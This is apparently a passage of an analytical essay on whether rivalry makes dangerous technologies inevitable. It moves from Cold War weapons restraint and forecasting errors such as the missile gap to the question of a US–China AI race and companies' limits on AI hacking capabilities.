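|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons | United States, 1969 | Little military use; nuclear weapons in hand | Yes |
| Radiological weapons | United States, Soviet Union and Britain, 1950s | Little military use; better weapons in hand | No known deployment, but Russian interest has revived |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | United States, 1964 | Ballistic missiles in hand; danger to allies | Yes, but Russia is testing one |
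| Missile defences | United States and Soviet Union, 1972 | Treaty; doubts that they would work | Ended in 2002 |
| Blinding lasers | Parties to the 1995 ban | Moral revulsion; treaty | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Nuclear weapons | South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | An ally's protection and pressure | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Sweden, 1960s | Cost; domestic opposition; hope of American help | Yes |

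Most of the cases in this table are consistent with the claim that rivalry makes dangerous weapons inevitable, because competition gives states no reason to spend money on bad weapons. Only a weapon that a state gave up despite a real advantage counts against the claim. The research group AI Impacts uses a similar test in its survey of "resisted technological temptations", meaning technologies that people passed up despite strong incentives to pursue them. Many of its examples are civilian, such as nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These examples show that societies can refuse something valuable, but usually no military rival stood to gain from the refusal.

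It is fair to ask whether a weapon that a state abandoned was worth having. But if the decision to abandon it is taken as proof that it was not, no case can ever count against inevitability. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies how governments control technology, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states have held back from promising technologies more often than people remember. In *No True Scotland*, written under the name criticalmaas, he objects to similar reasoning in debates about premodern societies. When someone finds a society that took an unusual technological path, determinists can reply that it was not a truly technological civilisation. Maas warns that excluding such cases can make a theory impossible to disprove, and recommends admitting them and then weighing them.

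One way to weigh these cases is by what officials thought before they decided. When the United States gave up germ weapons, most of its own experts already considered them nearly useless, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research. Pluto's military sponsors had doubts before the cancellation. Missile defence had more serious supporters in both countries, although many American scientists thought it would fail.

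Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all went without nuclear weapons, although Sweden's military leaders wanted them and the governments of South Korea and Taiwan took considerable risks to try to get them. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that every rival will build a powerful weapon, but not against the weaker claim that someone will, because the bomb already existed. They also suggest that a state can go without nuclear weapons more easily if another state's protect it, an option the leading rivals do not have.

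In none of these cases did two leading rivals both give up a weapon that each firmly believed would give it a large advantage. The ABM Treaty comes closest, but doubts about the technology made it easier to sign. The lack of such a case is the best historical support for the claim that rivalry makes dangerous technologies inevitable.

The restraints also lasted for different reasons. The American decision on germ weapons survived the discovery of massive Soviet cheating because it had never depended on Soviet behaviour. The ABM Treaty depended on both parties wanting to keep it, and it ended when one no longer did. This is a reason to trust restraint more when a state doesn't want the weapon, although such restraint is also the least impressive kind.

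### The weapons nobody remembers

A list of abandoned weapons is bound to be incomplete. The radiological programmes reached the testing stage but left little trace. Potter and colleagues spoke to senior officials who had inspected Iraq's weapons programmes for the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some did not know the details of the Iraqi radiological work or remembered it poorly. British files on the subject became unavailable in 2018 and reappeared in 2020, both times without explanation. Historians nearly overlooked these weapons even though governments had built and tested them, so they have probably missed many more that officials rejected as written proposals.

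Restraint looks rarer than it was because these cases are missing. But adding them might not fill the gap in the record, since officials presumably rejected most of those ideas early as unpromising.

Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it was. A list of successful cases made in 1975 could reasonably have included the Soviet Union, which had just falsely declared that it had no germ weapons. Some of the cases in the table may also be false. Blinding lasers, for example, would be fairly easy to hide.

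Hindsight also affects how we judge the weapons that states did build. If Truman had followed his scientists' advice against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and Stalin had somehow gone without it too, historians might now say that nobody had wanted it because it was too big for any city and had little military use. They might cite DuBridge's comparison with atomic bombs as proof. In fact, both countries built hydrogen bombs of ten megatons or more, and later replaced most of the largest ones with smaller warheads.

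## How often do states misjudge or exaggerate what a rival is building?

A government that builds a weapon because it expects a rival to build one is acting on a forecast. Some of the most expensive weapons programs were based on forecasts that were badly wrong, including the program that produced the first atomic bomb.

### A race against Germany

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. Many physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States knew their German colleagues and respected their ability. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped run the American atomic effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

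By then the German army had lost interest in a bomb. Its weapons office concluded in the winter of 1941–42 that atomic research would not produce one in time to affect the war. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who continued to fund a small reactor project. That month President Roosevelt approved a plan for full-scale American bomb factories. The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb, but the prediction that Germany would build one was already wrong when they made their largest commitment to building their own.

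By early 1944, British intelligence had largely worked out that German work on an atomic bomb was still at an early stage. The Americans were more doubtful until November, when a team following the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg that confirmed it.

In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalls thinking at Los Alamos that if the Americans were taking so long to build an atomic bomb, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, says he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

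Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority and most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling this forty years later, and because he had left, he may have judged those who stayed harshly.

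Fear of Germany had started the project, but the people running it had other reasons to finish it. By Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans began to fear that by the early 1960s there would be a "missile gap", with the Soviets having many more ICBMs than the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA forecast in late 1957 that the Soviets would have 100 by 1960, while the Air Force forecast 500. The columnist Joseph Alsop published figures,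 repeated in *The Growing Missile Gap*, of 2,000 Soviet ICBMs and 130 American ones for 1963.

The table compares the agencies' 1960 forecasts, which a CIA official listed in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with their revised figures in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). The agencies had much better spy satellite photographs by the time they revised the forecasts in September 1961.

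| Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Even the lowest of these figures was probably too high for 1961, since historians now usually put the number at four. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, four months before the Soviets did, and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

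Much of the error came from officials treating evidence that the Soviets could build the missiles as evidence that they would. Howard Stoertz told WGBH that the early forecasts gave figures for what the Soviets might have, depending on whether they ran a crash programme. Politicians then compared these possible totals with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. The defence secretary did not give Congress an estimate of what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960.

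The Soviets had a sensible reason to build few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome. In September 1961, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few while they developed a smaller missile. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that the Eisenhower administration was also partly skipping its first generation of missiles. American officials might have guessed from their own plans that the Soviets would wait for a better missile.

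The mistake was hard to correct because analysts had to show that the missiles were not there. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, describes how U-2 spy planes photographed the test sites but not most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Even so, Day's *Of myths and missiles* says there was no definitive proof until late 1961 that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not filled with missiles.

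High forecasts helped several groups. Each service knew that estimates of Soviet strength affected its share of the budget, and the Air Force would operate most of the American missiles built in response. The Army and Navy were competing with it for money, so they had a reason to prefer low figures. Their forecasts were more accurate, but Bird and Bird found little evidence behind anyone's numbers. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, saying on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us." The Arms Control Association finds it hard to be sure of anyone's motives, and people can sincerely believe a figure that suits them.

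The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged Americans to overestimate his missile force. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The United States similarly misled Moscow by feeding it false reports about American germ weapons.

By September 1961 the United States had already committed to a large build-up. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that it started or sped up after the Soviet successes of 1957. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for a fleet of 29 Polaris submarines, each with 16 missiles, and for the capacity to double production of Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. The head of Strategic Air Command wanted some 10,000 Minutemen, according to Gresham, ten times as many as the country eventually built.

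### Answering the rival or answering each other

Kennedy did not cancel the build-up when he learned how few missiles the Soviets had. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House aides said that 450 missiles would serve as well as the 950 that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was requesting. McNamara reportedly agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". Truman had faced similar pressure from Congress over the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

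In 1975, the Harvard scholars Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued that bargaining inside governments explains a great deal about which weapons a country has. In their account, laboratories propose what they know how to make, armed services protect their roles, firms want contracts, and legislators want jobs for their districts. The usual explanation at the time was action and reaction, in which each superpower builds weapons in response to the other.

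The missile gap fits both explanations. Soviet successes prompted the American build-up, while bargaining in Washington helped to decide its size.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, finds in *Innovation and the Arms Race* that new American weapons usually began at the bottom, with researchers and military officials, while Soviet leaders ordered new weapons in response to foreign developments. *How technology fuels the arms race* draws the same contrast and attributes it to the Soviet system. Secrecy and rigid organisation held back Soviet inventors, but central control let the government mass-produce an answer to an American invention.

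The Soviet order to build the hydrogen bomb came less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, which fits this account quite well. The ICBM fits it badly, since the Soviets tested one first. Their germ-weapons programme is a mixed case, because the scientist Yuri Ovchinnikov lobbied his superiors for it by warning of what the Americans might do.

If Evangelista is right, American restraint should have given the Soviets less to respond to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes that other nuclear powers would hold back if the United States did. Colin Gray, a strategist whose 1982 essay appears in *From the Archive* (2021), also rejected the simple action-reaction theory, which opponents of missile defence had used in 1968–70. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, summed up the objection in 1979: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build."

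The missile numbers partly support Brown. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based ICBMs in 1967, and the Soviets passed that number and went on to about 1,500. But a missile force takes years to design and build, so the Soviets may still have been responding to the American orders of 1961.

If American weapons come mainly from American laboratories and armed services, then "if we don't, they will" is partly an excuse. But the statement is true if Soviet weapons come mainly from the Soviet Union's own laboratories and services, because it would then build them whatever the United States did.

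### How missiles became accurate

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the most detailed argument that domestic institutions shape weapons. In *Inventing Accuracy*, he traces how nuclear missile guidance developed and denies that the missiles' growing accuracy was a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

A missile aimed at a city can miss by a kilometre and still destroy much of it, but one aimed at a missile in a concrete silo must land very close. A warhead's ability to destroy such a target grows roughly with

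Y^(2/3) / CEP²

where Y is the energy of the explosion and CEP, the "circular error probable", is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the miss distance is therefore worth as much as making the explosion eight times bigger. Extreme accuracy matters mainly to a country that wants to be able to destroy its rival's weapons. Between the first Minuteman in 1962 and the MX missile in 1986, American designers cut the CEP from about two kilometres to about 100 metres.

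In inertial guidance, instruments inside a missile measure its acceleration, and a computer works out its speed and position without any outside signal. In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow argued that this could not work over long distances, partly because the instruments can't distinguish acceleration from gravity. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had to build the devices and also persuade sponsors that they could work.

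Draper's laboratory predicted that it could make missile guidance more accurate. The Air Force wanted to be able to hit Soviet silos, and officials who believed the prediction paid for the work and planned missiles around it. The money bought better instruments and kept skilled workers together, so the prediction came true, and officials found the next one easier to believe. MacKenzie treats this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, an idea that Martin also identifies as a main theme of his later essays.

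Where nobody wanted extreme accuracy, the technology developed differently. Airlines also used inertial navigation, but they accepted an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight and wanted cheaper, more reliable instruments. The US Navy designed its Polaris missile to hit cities, and the office in charge cared more about finishing on time and staying distinct from the Air Force than about accuracy. The Navy did not have a missile that could reliably destroy silos until 1990, after long internal disputes and pressure from the Pentagon. France and China had too few missiles to destroy a superpower's arsenal, so they had little reason to seek such accuracy. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, add that American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 rocket but developed significantly different missiles.

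This is strong evidence that rivalry does not determine a weapon's form, but much weaker evidence that a country could have done without the weapon. Soviet missiles also became accurate enough by the late 1970s to worry Americans about their own silos. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that war and the threat of war force technical change, because states that fall behind expect defeat.

### Deciding without knowing

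Officials who overestimated a rival can fairly reply that they had to decide before they knew what it was building. Suppose that being unarmed against an armed rival would be 20 times as bad as running a needless programme. A government should then build if it thinks there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the rival is building. By that standard, the Allies were right to start the Manhattan Project, even though they overestimated Germany's bomb programme.

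The calculation leaves out any harm the programme does by provoking a rival or producing a weapon that somebody then uses. It supports building only while the chance stays above 5 per cent. A government that relies on it should therefore keep looking for evidence and be willing to stop, as Rotblat was.

States also underestimate programmes that exist, as the Americans did with the Soviet atomic bomb and later with Soviet germ weapons. German physicists underestimated the Allied atomic programme, though the Allies had overestimated theirs. When Heisenberg, a prisoner in England, heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the Americans had built an atomic bomb.

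These cases don't show how often states are wrong, because historians write more about famous mistakes than about forecasts that were roughly right. The American analysts who cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs in September 1961 also confirmed their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. They concluded that Soviet planners wanted more of these than the analysts had previously thought.

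A state that has misjudged a rival in one direction may also become more likely to err in the other. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had mostly been too low in the decade after the overestimates of the missile gap. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq discovered a much larger nuclear programme than Western governments had suspected. In 2002 American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it.

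An underestimate matters less if a state can safely go without the weapon, as the United States did with germ weapons.

### How a false belief can come true

A false belief about a rival's plans can come true if a government acts on it and the rival responds. Something like this may have happened after the missile gap. In September 1961 American analysts expected the growing number of protected American missile sites to influence how many missiles the Soviets wanted. The next month the Pentagon publicly declared that the United States was ahead. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. A later estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later, so anyone who had predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles in 1957 could argue that the prediction was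 only too early.

However, the Soviets had been urgently developing their second ICBM since about 1958, and the analysts thought Moscow had always wanted several hundred launchers. The Soviets would probably have built a substantial force even without the American build-up, which is more likely to have affected how large the force became and how quickly they built it.

American fear of a German bomb helped to produce a Soviet one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that this probably meant secret weapons research. Soviet spies were also reporting such research. Stalin approved a small programme, then gave it the highest priority after Hiroshima. Without an American bomb to match, the Soviet Union might well have built one eventually, but probably not by August 1949, when it tested its first.

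## Are the United States and China racing to build the same AI?

American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) also depends on a forecast about a rival. Many officials and company heads expect China to build the most powerful AI first if American companies slow down. They mainly mean large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also write software and carry out long tasks. Some expect these models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.

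### The case that there is a race

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" at the front of the plan. Officials wrote on the government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and security benefits.

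A government with the goal American officials have announced is in a prisoner's dilemma. It would want to build even if its rival didn't, so "if we don't, they will" is not its main reason for building. American officials may also sincerely fear a Chinese lead, but their announced goal doesn't depend on that fear.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, comes closer to arguing from the four premises. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes China as the only other country with well-funded and highly talented laboratories pursuing the most advanced AI, and China's Communist Party as "highly motivated" to lead. In the first of its two scenarios for that year, the United States tightens its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it does not tighten them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic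 fears that the Party would use such models for automated repression and in its armed forces. It also thinks a close race would push companies on both sides to release models sooner and with fewer precautions.

Anthropic would gain commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong. A bigger weakness is that neither scenario has both countries slowing down. The British officer who recommended a railway to Seistan in 1903 left out the same possibility. Anthropic does support talks with Chinese experts on safety, and expects them to go better if the United States is well ahead.

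### Can China build it?

Chinese companies can build advanced models, but it is less clear whether they could develop a new ability first, or whether they would advance as fast without American work to learn from.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average lag of open models at about four months in September. These figures compare released models, so they may not reflect unreleased models that laboratories have finished.

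The gap in computing power, or "compute", is much wider. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as its American competitor Nvidia.

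Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite photographs to measure the cooling equipment on four buildings, and worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Combining this with figures for Huawei's chip sales, they estimate that the site has as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the range is about an eighth.

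A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, but Kahl's figures also show a large American advantage. Electricity may be China's best hope of narrowing the gap. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of its power supply could help, although abundant electricity is of limited use without enough good chips.

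Surprisingly, China is only months behind the United States despite having much less compute. Anthropic says this is because Chinese laboratories smuggle American chips, rent them in other countries, and copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

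Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent many years in China, thinks such explanations underrate Chinese researchers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he points out that researchers in China now publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that most or all laboratories distil one another's models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he adds that a Chinese food-delivery company used only Huawei chips to train a very large model that was just a few months behind the best American ones. This is the best evidence that China could continue without American hardware, though it doesn't show that China could do without American ideas.

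Ideas can spread even when a company tries to keep them secret. Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Goncharov made much the same claim about how the American Bravo test affected Soviet physicists.

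The premise that the rival can build it is therefore true of China, but partly because American companies go first. If those companies stopped advancing, Chinese laboratories would have fewer answers to copy and fewer proven methods to aim for. They would probably still advance, but more slowly, depending on how much they rely on American work. The extent of that reliance may soon become clearer. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that in November 2026 the American government and American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If they do, that will be good evidence for Anthropic's explanation, but Kimi's lag in early December came too soon after these measures to test it.

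### What China says it wants

China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The United States imposed its broad controls on chip exports five years later, so this goal was not a response to them. The goal does not specify what kind of AI the government wanted.

More recent Chinese plans focus mostly on using AI throughout the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI+, China's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

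Chinese laboratories are more ambitious about AGI than the government is. According to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing it, but they have had much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that an expert from a leading Chinese university said in Tokyo that the big companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea was not driving Party policy.

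Public plans are weak evidence of what a government intends. The Soviet Union, for example, falsely declared in 1975 that it had no germ weapons. But a national effort to build AGI would need an enormous amount of compute in one place, which is harder to hide than a germ laboratory. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise compute.

Beijing has also passed up a chance to go faster. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip that Graylin thinks is about twice as good as Huawei's. The Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy it, and Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had still sold them none some months later. Graylin argues that a country racing to AGI would have taken the chips. This is persuasive evidence that Beijing is not in a hurry, but a government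 expecting a long contest might also refuse the chips, to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Chinese companies seem more eager for American chips than their government is. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia.

Graylin also rejects the claim that China would never slow down for safety, pointing out that companies there must have their models checked before release and that regulators have checked more than 700. These checks cover political messages as well as safety, so they show that China is willing to regulate AI, but not that it would give up a powerful ability. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

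Whether China would keep building AI if the United States held back depends on the kind of AI. China would almost certainly keep building AI for factories, offices and hospitals, because it wants the economic benefits. There is much weaker evidence that it would spend whatever it took to reach superintelligence first. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls China an "aggressive fast follower", and a follower might not go far beyond a leader that had stopped.

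American policy could still change China's aims. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race may create one, because each country takes the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent. There is some evidence of this. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. These are two people's reactions, and they don't show what the leadership decided.

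Chinese chips are a better-documented case, but a disputed one. Graylin says that when the American restrictions began, officials called his friends in the Chinese chip industry to offer money and help finding customers. Later rules required data centres to buy some Chinese chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big support programmes for the industry years before the restrictions. Both are probably right, since China wanted its own chips anyway and the restrictions gave its chipmakers customers who had previously preferred Nvidia.

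### More like electricity than a bomb

AI has many uses, so it is harder to refuse than a hydrogen bomb, which has one purpose and is something a country either has or doesn't. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads into many kinds of work, and yields its main benefits only after people have changed other things to suit it. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor, but much more from giving each machine its own motor and removing the shafts and belts.

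Ding and Dafoe argue that these technologies change military power slowly and in many ways, including by making the whole economy more productive. Armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry benefit most. Russia's military pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but being first did little for Russia. The country's electrical industry was weak, so its armed forces could not take full advantage of electricity. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

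If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China are not racing to reach a single invention. Kahl thinks they may lead in different areas, with American firms ahead in the most advanced models and Chinese firms ahead in cheap models and in AI for machines and factories. Asking either country to refuse AI altogether would be like asking it to refuse electricity. A government could still refuse particular uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets, or particular steps, such as training a model beyond a certain size.

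The comparison doesn't support every argument against there being a race. Arbel and Tokson say that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks, but Ding and Dafoe think countries that fall behind in a general-purpose technology won't necessarily catch up, because they may lack the industry to use the technology. A lead could therefore last even without a finish line, and China's strength in manufacturing could matter as much as America's lead in models.

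AI may also have military effects much faster than electricity did. Anthropic expects a government with a new model to deploy new cyberattack or targeting abilities "in weeks, not years". Graylin doubts this for the American military, where approving a model for classified work can take more than a year. He may be right about weapons and battle plans, but hacking needs far less new equipment, and a model that can find software flaws is dangerous as soon as somebody uses it. Electricity had no close equivalent, so Ding and Dafoe's argument fits most uses of AI better than it fits hacking.

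### Would American companies slow down without China?

American AI companies compete with one another as well as with China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the American government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The government figure leaves out military spending, but investors still drive most of the work. They have a great deal to gain. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year.

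An American company that slowed down alone could lose customers to another American company. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design on which today's language models depend, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Even if every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have strong reasons to release better models before the others did.

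China does add to the commercial pressure. Cloutier and colleagues report that open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich, at a fraction of the cost, and that people therefore fear for the leading laboratories' profits. That could push American companies to move faster so that customers keep paying for their models. But this pressure is still competition for customers, and an American company offering the same models at the same price would have much the same effect.

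Graylin says that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, have both said they would like to slow down but cannot because China won't. They may well mean it, but neither could safely slow down while the other kept going, so they would also need a rule that bound every American company. People who object to such a rule most often cite China. China therefore affects what the American government does more than what any one company would do alone.

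Companies have used this objection for years. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the White House for the Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules.

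OpenAI began using the argument before it had a product to sell. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

People have also used the same fear of China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to limit chip sales to China so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. They all agree that there is a race but draw different conclusions, which often suit their businesses, so the race is probably not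 what persuaded them. Anthropic is partly an exception, since its founders worried about dangerous AI before they had much to sell.

Critics of the race also have backers with interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two research centres whose people helped to shape the American chip controls. But an argument that is useful to a lobbyist can still be true. Satellite photographs, not the Air Force's motives, showed that its estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong. For AI, the nearest equivalents are measurements of chips, data centres and models. These show that China is a capable rival some way behind the United States, but they can't show what China would do if the United States stopped.

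### Two companies that held something back

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software by itself and combine them into an attack. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. In the month after they got access, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

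Anthropic delayed a general release by about two months, but it did not refuse to build or sell such models. The delay still helped, because every flaw fixed in that time was one fewer for later attackers to use. Waiting much longer might have helped less. Graylin points to tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already publicly available, did as well at hacking as Mythos. So an American competitor was enough to limit what Anthropic could keep from attackers by delaying its own release.

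The American government then went further than Anthropic had. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its new model offline because of possible cyberattacks, and about two weeks later had OpenAI limit access to its next model. These restrictions were also temporary, at least for Fable 5, which was on Mozilla's price list by September. But a government that had promised to win the race restricted its own leading companies when it thought a particular danger was serious enough.

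Moonshot weakened the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model instead of postponing the release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

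This is a small but real refusal by a Chinese company competing with richer American ones. It is also a change. Earlier in the year, according to Anthropic, an outside assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests about weapons far less often than American models did. Moonshot's motives are uncertain. It may have feared misuse, expected trouble from regulators or wanted to reassure foreign customers. The refusal may not last, because Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in November. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

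The 81 per cent score casts doubt on the hope that China's practical aims will keep it away from dangerous AI. Moonshot had tried to make its model worse at hacking, but the model was still more than twice as good at it as its predecessor. Much of the skill presumably came from learning to write and understand software, which is among the most valuable things these models do. A country that wanted AI only for its offices and factories would want that ability too.

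## Is losing an AI race worse than both sides running it?

A country whose AI models are three months behind its rival's loses some customers and uses slightly worse software. No sensible government would risk a catastrophe to avoid that. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that no country came to rule others by getting electricity or the car first. Anyone who claims that losing an AI race is worse than both sides running it therefore needs a reason to think AI will be different.

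### What a decisive lead would require

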